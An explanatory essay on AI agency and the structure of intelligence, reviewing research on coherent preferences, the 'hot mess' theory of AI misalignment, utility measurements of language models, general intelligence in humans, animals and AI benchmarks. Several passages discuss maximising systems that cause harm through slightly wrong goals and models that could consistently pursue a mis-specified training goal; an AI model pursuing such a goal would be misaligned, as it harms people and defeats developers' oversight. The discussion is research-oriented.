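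Pressure towards coherent preferences might not even make them more coherent. Grace imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. Its preferences are still circular, because apples beat bananas, bananas equal oranges, oranges now equal pears, and pears beat apples. Grace guesses that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones.

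No physical machine can fully maximise expected utility, because the calculation is too large. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser, and places these on a spectrum. An ordinary thermostat is near one end, followed by one that also controls the windows and, much further along, by a system that will upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. People fall somewhere on the spectrum too. Grace suspects there may be several spectrums, since a tendency to make yourself more consistent could be separate from how consistent you already are.

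A useful machine could be less of a maximiser than a person. Grace describes one that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would not search for new ways to tidy the house, and it would have no tendency to become more consistent unless one of its rules happened to concern self-improvement.

Companies have reasons to want more agency than this. A customer who can hand over a whole project, strategy included, saves more labour than one who has to specify each step. But if maximisers do great damage when their instructions are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to avoid them. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. Grace therefore expects the market to favour an intermediate level of agency. She thinks this level would probably be higher than is good for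 society, because some of the damage would fall on people other than the customer.

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that superhuman capability could arrive as a set of services, each performing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a chip. Some services would develop better services, so the set could improve quickly without containing an agent with plans for the world.

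A group of systems can have inconsistent preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three systems decide by majority vote. From best to worst, one ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle, like those of the agent who met the dealer.

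Drexler showed that an alternative to a single powerful agent exists, but it is less clear that people would choose it. Someone has to decide which services to use and combine the results, which is the kind of work Grace's customer would like to hand over.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel rejects the reward-maximising model of the mind behind this discussion. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he writes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat the dangers of reward-maximising AI as dangers of AI in general. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's theory of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind is a complex, self-organising system that keeps outgrowing what it was as its environment changes with it. He still takes superintelligence seriously, and expects the gap between it and us to be more like that between a person and a mouse or a bacterium than that between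 Einstein and a village idiot. But his alternative is much vaguer than the model it would replace, and it isn't obviously safer, since a mind that outgrows its goals could also outgrow the ones that protected people.

### Asking people which minds are consistent

Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess theory" is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He wanted evidence rather than more argument, so in 2023 he surveyed 14 acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning. Four people listed 60 entities in total: AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans, and institutions. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence and six by coherence. He didn't tell them the hypothesis, and nobody ranked both qualities.

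Within each of three groups (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the entities that people judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent. The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. He also noted that clever behaviour may just look incoherent to people who don't understand it. A crow, for example, might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we can explain less of what it does.

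The question he gave to the coherence rankers also combined two measures, how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. A woman with a career, three children and a choir scores low on the first but may not undermine herself at all.

A less coherent agent can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. If the total rises tenfold while the fraction drops from 80% to 40%, the agent is still five times as effective. A commenter on a forum copy of his post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, objected that his reassuring conclusion seems to require that agents can harm only those less coherent than themselves. Humans have wiped out many species that the people who ranked coherence for him would presumably have judged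 more coherent than humans. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* recommends asking how much influence a system has over its surroundings rather than how coherent it is.

### Measuring the errors of AI models

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote a paper that used measurements instead of opinions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of AI models into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. If a bathroom scale always reads 3 kg too high, its average squared error is 9, and all of it is bias. If a scale reads 3 kg too high half the time and 3 kg too low the other half, its average squared error is still 9, but all of it is variance. The paper's measure, "error-incoherence", is the variance divided by the total error, so the first scale scores 0 and the second scores 1. A model that consistently pursues the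 wrong goal should resemble the first scale.

They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open Qwen3 model, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. They ran each model about 30 times on each task to see how much its answers varied.

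The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more random their errors were. This could be because hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts showed more randomness than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model produces it, so the result may reflect the questions rather than the models.

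Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of random error for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini helped much more, and the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. But an agent acting in the world often can't try something several times and average the results.

Model size had mixed effects. As the Qwen3 models grew, the random share of their errors fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but the bias fell much faster. They seem to have learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue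 it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues inferred that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM's forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) replied that the share of a model's error that comes from variance can't support this. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth is almost perfect, yet nearly all of its error counts as incoherent. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as highly coherent. The post also read most of the results on model size as showing either no trend or more coherence in larger models.

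The researchers accepted part of the criticism. They said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence.

The paper also gives a reason to worry that a very capable system with a badly chosen training goal could pursue that goal consistently, as the optimiser model predicts. In their experiments, Hägele and colleagues saw no serious mismatch between what developers wanted and what they rewarded. Where developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because the other kinds of error shrink towards zero.

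### Measuring the preferences of AI models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested for circular preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models had to reply with a single letter. The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and combined the replies.

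They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model doesn't always give the same reply, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits all the replies, the more the model's preferences resemble a single ranking.

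The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest, the probability that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% if a coin flip decided each pair. Larger models also valued a lottery at closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or placed them after long extracts from software projects.

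This is good evidence that the models' answers are far from random, but a stated preference is weak evidence about what a system will do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

An agent's preferences can be free of cycles at any one moment and still conflict over time. *Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other amounts later fit a hyperbolic curve, and that larger models fit this type of curve better than smaller ones. For example, an agent with such a curve might value a payment at its amount divided by (1 + 0.1 × the delay in months). It would take $1,000 today over $1,050 next month, which is worth about $955 to it. But it would prefer $1,050 in 61 months to $1,000 in 60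 months, and if asked again after 60 months, it would switch to the $1,000.

### Why both results can hold

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' stated preferences are more consistent, and Hägele and colleagues found that size doesn't reliably remove randomness from models' errors. These results are compatible because a model can state consistent preferences and still make different mistakes each time it tries to act on them.

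The methods differ in ways that would produce this contrast even in a single model. A one-letter reply leaves little room for small deviations to add up, while a software repair can take up to 250 messages. Mazeika and colleagues also combined many replies before fitting the utilities, and combining answers reduced the variance in the tests with o4-mini. The small networks that imitated the optimiser show how the two findings could both be true, since they learned the target before they could reliably reach it.

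Some commenters on RobertM's critique expect the randomness to become less of a problem because AI companies want systems that can stay on task through long projects. That seems likely, since a system that keeps getting sidetracked can't finish them. But this favours consistency within a project. A machine could pursue each assignment single-mindedly and start an unrelated one the next day, as a good contractor does. For one goal to govern all its assignments, something would have to make it trade them off against each other, and the need to finish long projects doesn't do that.

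## Is human intelligence one thing?

A machine that stays on task still needs the abilities the task requires. People who expect a superintelligence often assume that these abilities occur together, so a machine far better than us at planning would also be far better at most other things. The main evidence for this comes from humans, because people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones.

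### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in his 1904 paper *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He tested the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire on how small a difference they could detect between two tones, two weights or two shades. He also obtained a ranking of their brightness at school work. To measure common sense, he invited the oldest child to his house and asked her to rank the others by their "sharpness and common sense out of school". The second oldest came in as she left and ranked them independently. The rankings for brightness and common sense correlated at 0.55 on average, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

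Spearman compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling tones apart. Every correlation was positive, from 0.40 between music and telling tones apart to 0.83 between classics and French. He concluded that different intellectual activities draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

Spearman also claimed that general intelligence and a general ability to tell sensations apart coincide completely. In the village school, the two had an average correlation of only 0.38. He corrected this for measurement error and got 1.01, which is higher than a correlation can be. He then averaged it with other estimates to reach almost exactly 1. A sample of twenty-four children is too small to support such a strong claim, and he admitted that his general law needed far more evidence.

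The positive correlations have held up much better, and psychologists now call them the positive manifold. But *g versus c* notes that low, zero and even negative correlations often turn up in the hundreds of data sets behind the leading theory of general intelligence.

### Extracting one factor

Three tests are enough to show how researchers derive a general factor, or g, from the correlations between test scores. These figures are from a group of Scottish people who took the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. In block design, they copied patterns with coloured blocks, and in digit span, they repeated strings of digits.

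| | Vocabulary | Block design | Digit span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Block design | 0.45 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Digit span | 0.46 | 0.32 | 1 |

The one-factor model treats each score as g multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a part that is specific to the test. The specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If the loadings are a, b and c, then:

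- a × b = 0.45
- a × c = 0.46
- b × c = 0.32

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.45 × 0.46 / 0.32 = 0.647. The loading of vocabulary is therefore 0.804, and the other two loadings are 0.560 and 0.572.

A test's squared loading is the share of the variance in people's scores that g accounts for. Here the shares are 65%, 31% and 33%, with an average of 43%. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives the usual figure as 40–60% and reports that g also predicts school results, job performance and income. These percentages describe differences between people, so they don't mean that one general ability accounts for half of anyone's thinking.

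Three equations with three unknowns nearly always have a solution, so checking the model requires a fourth test. Object assembly, a kind of jigsaw puzzle, had a correlation of 0.32 with vocabulary in the same group, so its loading should be 0.32 / 0.804, or about 0.40. The model then predicts a correlation of 0.22 between object assembly and block design, but the actual correlation was 0.58. Both tests involve fitting shapes together, so people probably also differ in a spatial ability that has little to do with vocabulary.

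Psychologists deal with such clusters by arranging abilities in a hierarchy. John Carroll, who reanalysed hundreds of data sets for his 1993 book *Human Cognitive Abilities*, put narrow abilities at the bottom and, above them, broad ones such as visual ability, acquired knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, so he put g at the top. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had stopped at the broad abilities. Test scores can therefore be described correctly in terms of both one general ability and many narrower ones.

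### Three explanations for the same table

The general factor, g, summarises the correlations, but it may not cause them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two kinds of summary that g could be. It could be like the temperature measured by several mediocre thermometers, which agree because the temperature causes all their readings. Or it could be like an economic index, which summarises many figures but doesn't cause any of them.

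Spearman viewed g, the general factor in intelligence test scores, as a single underlying capacity. He later suggested that it was a form of mental energy, and other researchers have proposed mental speed or working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). Van der Maas and colleagues object that after a century of research, there is still no consensus on what g is or how it works in the brain.

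The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor, according to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009). Suppose a mind contains 1,000 small processes, which Thomson called bonds, and people differ in each one independently. Vocabulary draws on 647 of them, block design on 313 and digit span on 327, each set chosen at random. Vocabulary and block design will then share about 203 bonds, so their correlation is 203 divided by the square root of 647 × 313, or 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.46 and 0.32 for the other two pairs. All three correlations match the table, although the model includes no single general capacity.

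Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies that a bond that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson only divided g into smaller parts. He also points out that hard problems have steps that depend on one another, and a bigger pool of bonds doesn't explain how a mind coordinates them. Both points seem fair, but an engineer would still find it much easier to improve one thing than several hundred.

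Other critics have argued that Thomson's model predicts general impairment after brain damage, whereas the impairment is sometimes very specific. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust the evidence for such objections is.

**Abilities that help each other grow.** A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, which improves her reasoning, which in turn helps her work out what new words mean. Van der Maas's mutualism model borrows its mathematics from the study of interacting animal populations:

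dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ its growth rate and Kᵢ the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help it gets from ability j, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a bonus from the others.

In a version of the model with only vocabulary and reasoning, and M set to 0.5 in both directions, a child whose limits are both 3 ends up at 6 in each. If her reasoning limit were 6 instead, her reasoning would reach 10 and her vocabulary would reach 8, even with the same vocabulary limit. When the two limits vary equally across children and are uncorrelated, the final levels correlate at 0.8, or at about 0.38 if M is 0.2. The full model has many more abilities, and van der Maas and colleagues report that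 weak links between a few of them are enough to produce the positive manifold.

### Why the correlations cannot decide

Better statistics on the same test scores would not settle the matter. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) calls Thomson's and Spearman's models "statistically indistinguishable". Van der Maas and colleagues similarly report that if every ability helps every other equally, the mutualism model implies exactly the same table of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

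The factor doesn't have to be the same thing in different people. *Heterogeneous item populations across individuals* (2021) proves that a one-factor pattern can appear when different people rely on unrelated abilities, as long as each person uses only one throughout the test. For example, some people might solve every puzzle by talking it through and others by picturing it. The scores could fit a single factor even if the two skills are unrelated.

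*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* compared the theories using data from 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a g model did. This is some evidence for mutualism, but the study covered only two abilities over a short period, and an unmeasured factor, such as good teaching, could have helped both. Van der Maas and colleagues think all three explanations may be partly true.

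The difference matters for predicting what happens when someone improves one part of a mind. If a single capacity underlies every task, improving it helps with all of them. On Thomson's account, a new process helps only the tasks that use it. Under mutualism, an improvement spreads only along the links that exist in that mind, and a machine might lack the links that human children have.

### Gardner and Sternberg

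According to two well-known theories, IQ tests leave out much of intelligence. Howard Gardner's *Frames of Mind* (1983) proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Gardner used evidence that IQ testers don't normally collect, such as cases of brain injury that damage speech but spare musical ability, and prodigies who excel in only one field.

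Robert Sternberg's theory from the 1980s distinguishes analytical, creative and practical intelligence. Someone with practical intelligence picks up things nobody teaches explicitly, such as which colleague to talk to before a difficult meeting. Sternberg thought IQ tests mostly measure the analytical kind. His list is closer than Gardner's to the "many virtues" critique because it separates solving a problem someone sets you from getting something done.

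The standard criticism of both theories is that the supposedly separate abilities still correlate. Spearman's data already contained examples. The schoolboys' rank in music correlated at 0.51 with their rank in mathematics and 0.63 with their rank in classics, and the village children whose friends said they had common sense tended to be good at school work.

But a correlation of 0.5 is only moderate. If a boy is ahead of about 98% of his classmates in mathematics, the best guess is that he is ahead of about 84% of them in music. That is well above average, but several classmates could easily be better. So the critics of a single scale are right that brilliance in one field doesn't guarantee brilliance in another, though they are wrong if they mean that human abilities are unrelated.

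### From people to machines

Even a perfect theory of g would not give us a scale for machines. If everyone's score on every test doubled, the correlations between tests and each person's standing on g would stay the same, because g describes differences between people. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, call g a feature of a population. Researchers can run the same analysis on a population of AI models, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) does, but the resulting factor describes differences among those models.

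IQ has the same problem. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 77 billion should have an IQ of 200 or more. Test makers therefore have nobody to calibrate such a score on, and an "IQ of 1,000" for a machine has no meaning on this scale.

The choice of test questions makes the comparison even harder. Test makers drop questions that everyone gets right, because these don't reveal differences between people. Nearly every adult can recognise a cup from an unfamiliar angle or tell that a friend is joking, so IQ tests don't check for these abilities. We can safely assume that a person who does well on the vocabulary section has them too, but we can't assume this of a machine with the same score, because our evidence that the abilities go together comes from people.

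Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose two measures that don't depend on a population. They plot an agent's success rate against the difficulty of the problems. The area under the curve is the agent's *capability*, and its *generality* is higher the more sharply the curve drops from complete success to zero. For example, an agent that solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none beyond has a capability of 5. An agent that solves half the problems at every level up to 10, and none beyond, also has a capability of 5, but it is less general because it fails at many easy problems. On a set of letter puzzles, one person was more general than a particular program but less capable. The two measures separate ideas that the term "general intelligence" combines. But someone has to decide how difficult each problem is, much as someone has to choose the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. A problem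 that is hard for a person may be easy for a program.

### Do animals have a g factor?

Reports of a general factor in animals are evidence that g is not only a by-product of schools and IQ tests. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists such reports for other primates, mice, dogs and some birds, with the factor typically accounting for around 40% of the variation. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reviews a series of experiments in which mice did five different learning tasks. All the correlations between tasks were positive, and the general factor explained 38–43% of the variance. Mice that did well on the tasks also tended to have better working memory, as is true of people.

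Not every species shows a single general factor. Tests on song sparrows produced two factors, possibly because individual birds performed inconsistently from year to year. In Flaim and Blaisdell's own study of 22 pigeons, the result depended on whether reaction time was included. They tested how well the birds learned to match pictures, remembered a picture after a delay, and adapted when the rewarded choice changed, as well as how quickly they reacted. With reaction time included, the results formed two components, and neither had a positive loading for every task. Without it, every task had a positive loading on the main component. Flaim and Blaisdell had a reason to leave it out, since they couldn't separate a pigeon's decision time from its movement time. But a result that depends on a single task is weak evidence, especially with so few birds.

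Researchers also dispute what the animal studies measure. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* warns that several supposedly different tasks may all test how quickly an animal learns to associate a cue with a reward. Motivation could also affect scores on several tasks, since a hungry or bold animal may do better whenever the reward is food. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) adds that the usual statistical methods can give misleading results when researchers misapply them.

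The animal evidence makes it less likely that g is purely a product of human schooling and test design. But each study ranks mice against mice or pigeons against pigeons, so the evidence doesn't put the species on one scale. The same kind of task can also relate to the general factor differently in different species. Flaim and Blaisdell report that simple associative learning correlates with the general factor in mice and birds, whereas an early study of children found no link between such a task and IQ. In people, the link appears with harder versions, such as learning arbitrary pairs of words. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that the simple task may be harder for animals because they have never seen anything like it.

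*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* recommends comparing specific abilities that researchers can define and measure. A pigeon and a person can both try to remember a picture for ten seconds, and we can compare how well they do without deciding how much more intelligent the person is.

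## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

Researchers can repeat Spearman's exercise with AI models in place of schoolchildren and benchmarks in place of school subjects. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing models, such as exam questions in chemistry or bugs to fix in real software. The studies mostly find that a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, but their explanations for this differ much more.

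### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models, using a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as a maths test and a coding test. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test.

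Earlier studies disagreed about how many factors lie behind such correlations. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found a single general factor. The *ADELE technical blog*, on AI evaluation, attributes this disagreement partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a set of tests that covers most of human intelligence, and machines may need a different set.

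In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, they found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it "achievement" rather than intelligence, because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge and gave little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

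Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what is left, and so on. Epoch included only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and it estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

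The first component captured about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The weights were fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for a set of very hard science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research mathematics test. The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at long tasks on a computer but relatively bad at understanding video and at advanced maths. A colleague who saw the list of benchmarks recognised the pattern as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

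Half the variance is similar to the share that g accounts for in people, while Ilić and Gignac's 66% is higher. The share depends on the tests as well as the models, so the higher figure doesn't show that their models were more uniform. Epoch's data included video, games and office work, and one factor usually explains less of the variance when the tests are more varied.

### Better models, or just newer ones?

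Models could show a strong common factor even if their abilities were unrelated. Suppose that scores in translation and arithmetic vary independently among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points each, and that developers raise both averages by 10 points a year. If we pool equal numbers of models from five successive years, the two scores will correlate at about 0.89, even though their correlation within each year is zero.

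*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, tries to remove this effect. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but only 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, short programs and graduate-level science. The first component, or common factor, accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark, but the common factor still accounted for 77% of what remained.

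That 77% follows almost directly from the correlations. If k benchmarks have similar weights and an average correlation of r, the first component's share of the variance is about

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Krakauer's corrected scores had an average correlation of 0.71, so the share is (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5, or 77%. With five unrelated benchmarks it would be 20%.

Release date is therefore only part of the explanation. Epoch AI points out that general capability also depends strongly on computing power. Companies often release a large model and a small, cheap one at the same time, and the large one is usually better at nearly everything. Models also learn from many of the same texts, since developers all draw on the internet. Krakauer's correction removes neither influence. If the factor came entirely from computing power, it would resemble the finding that children at well-funded schools do better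 in every subject, which reflects the schools' budgets and doesn't show whether the subjects share a skill.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

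Abilities have risen together in some AI systems but not in others. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, was superhuman at the board game go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text, and this made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that data might also improve other abilities.

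The distinction matters most for abilities that nobody has tested. We can expect those to improve too in the deep world, but in the contingent world they may stay poor until someone trains them. We could check which world we are in by giving models a very unusual test and seeing whether their scores on the general factor predict the results. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tests are unusual for a model.

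### Has the common factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. On his five benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from April to September 2024. He thinks every laboratory was using the same approach of bigger models and more data in the first period, and that they began to specialise in the second.

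This is plausible, but each percentage comes from only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference. He had scores on his four older benchmarks for four models from after September 2024. Among those, the first component's share was 64%, and there was a hint of a second factor that separated careful reasoning from broad recall, but four models are too few to test this. In the samples he could test, the second factor was never larger than chance would explain.

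He also reports that the general factor "rotated" when DeepSeek V3 joined the sample, meaning that the benchmarks' weights in it changed. He connects this with models handing routine work to tools such as code interpreters. The rotation was only 6.4 degrees, so the old and new weights are almost identical (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99). Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample shifts the factor by nearly as much, so the result may reflect one unusual model rather than a broader change among models.

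Krakauer claims that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities, but subtracting that factor itself produces negative correlations. After the subtraction, he found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and inferred that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. If we subtract a student's average mark from their marks in five subjects, the remainders must add up to zero, so high ones are balanced by low ones. If the remainders vary equally in every subject, their correlations average exactly −0.25 across students, whether or not any trade-off exists. Krakauer's benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so his calculation was almost the same as this one and gave a similar average.

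Competition maths and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated after the subtraction, at 0.59, and so did school arithmetic and short programs, at 0.53. This suggests that models, like people, have clusters of related abilities below the general factor.

### How the Epoch index works

Epoch uses the agreement between benchmarks to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Individual benchmarks can't show progress over many years because once every good model gets nearly full marks, developers move on to a harder test that the older models never took. The index links the old and new tests through models that took both. If model B gets 90% on the old test and 30% on the new one, that gives some indication of how much harder the new test is. We can then compare model A, which took only the old test, with model C, which took only the new one.

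The calculation assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should get 50% of the questions right, one at 150 should get 88%, and one at 160 should get 98%. Beyond that, the benchmark barely separates one model from another. Epoch estimates C, D and a together for all the models and benchmarks by finding the values that best fit the known scores.

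The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, gives the latest record as 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, up from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023. Fable 5.2 therefore leads GPT-5 by 24 points, while GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 20. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer.

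Even the gaps between models' scores depend on the assumed curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. Another curve might change the gaps but keep the models in the same order. Claims that progress is accelerating therefore depend on the curve, because they are about the size of the gaps.

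The index also produces a number for any model with enough scores, however uneven they are. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very good in its own field. Epoch also publishes separate indices for maths, software and cybersecurity. A model might perform at the level of 160 in maths while its general score is 155.

Epoch's method needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out ratings based on head-to-head contests, including some in which people compare two models' work and vote for the one they prefer. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' results on Chollet's ARC puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where users vote in this way, and found that the models with better ARC scores weren't necessarily the ones people preferred. So the general factor may be weaker on problems without a checkable answer,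 which include most problems that call for good judgement or tact.

### Which model is best?

Models can have different strengths even when there is a strong general factor. These scores, in per cent, come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they share a column.

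| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
| RoboDojo (control of a simulated two-armed robot) | 64.9 | 29.8 | not given |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is the best of the three models at business workflows and the worst at coding and science. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beats it on two of the three benchmarks they share, but Carbon has the higher average, 60.0 to 58.3. If the business test counts half as much as the others, Astra leads 61.7 to 61.2. So neither model is more capable overall until someone decides how much business workflows matter.

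Anthropic's model, on the other hand, beats Astra on all four benchmarks, so it scores higher overall under any set of positive weights. This is called *Pareto dominance*, which means that one system is at least as good as another in every respect and better in at least one. We can therefore call one model more capable than another without a common scale, though here only on these four tests. Companies choose which results to publicise when they launch a model, and a different set of tests might not show dominance.

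The sizes of the gaps are just as uneven. Fable 5.2 is about 4 points ahead of Astra in coding and 35 points ahead in robot control. It also improved on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, by 14 points in coding and 37 in robot control. Anyone guessing the robot results from the coding results would have correctly expected an improvement but greatly underestimated its size.

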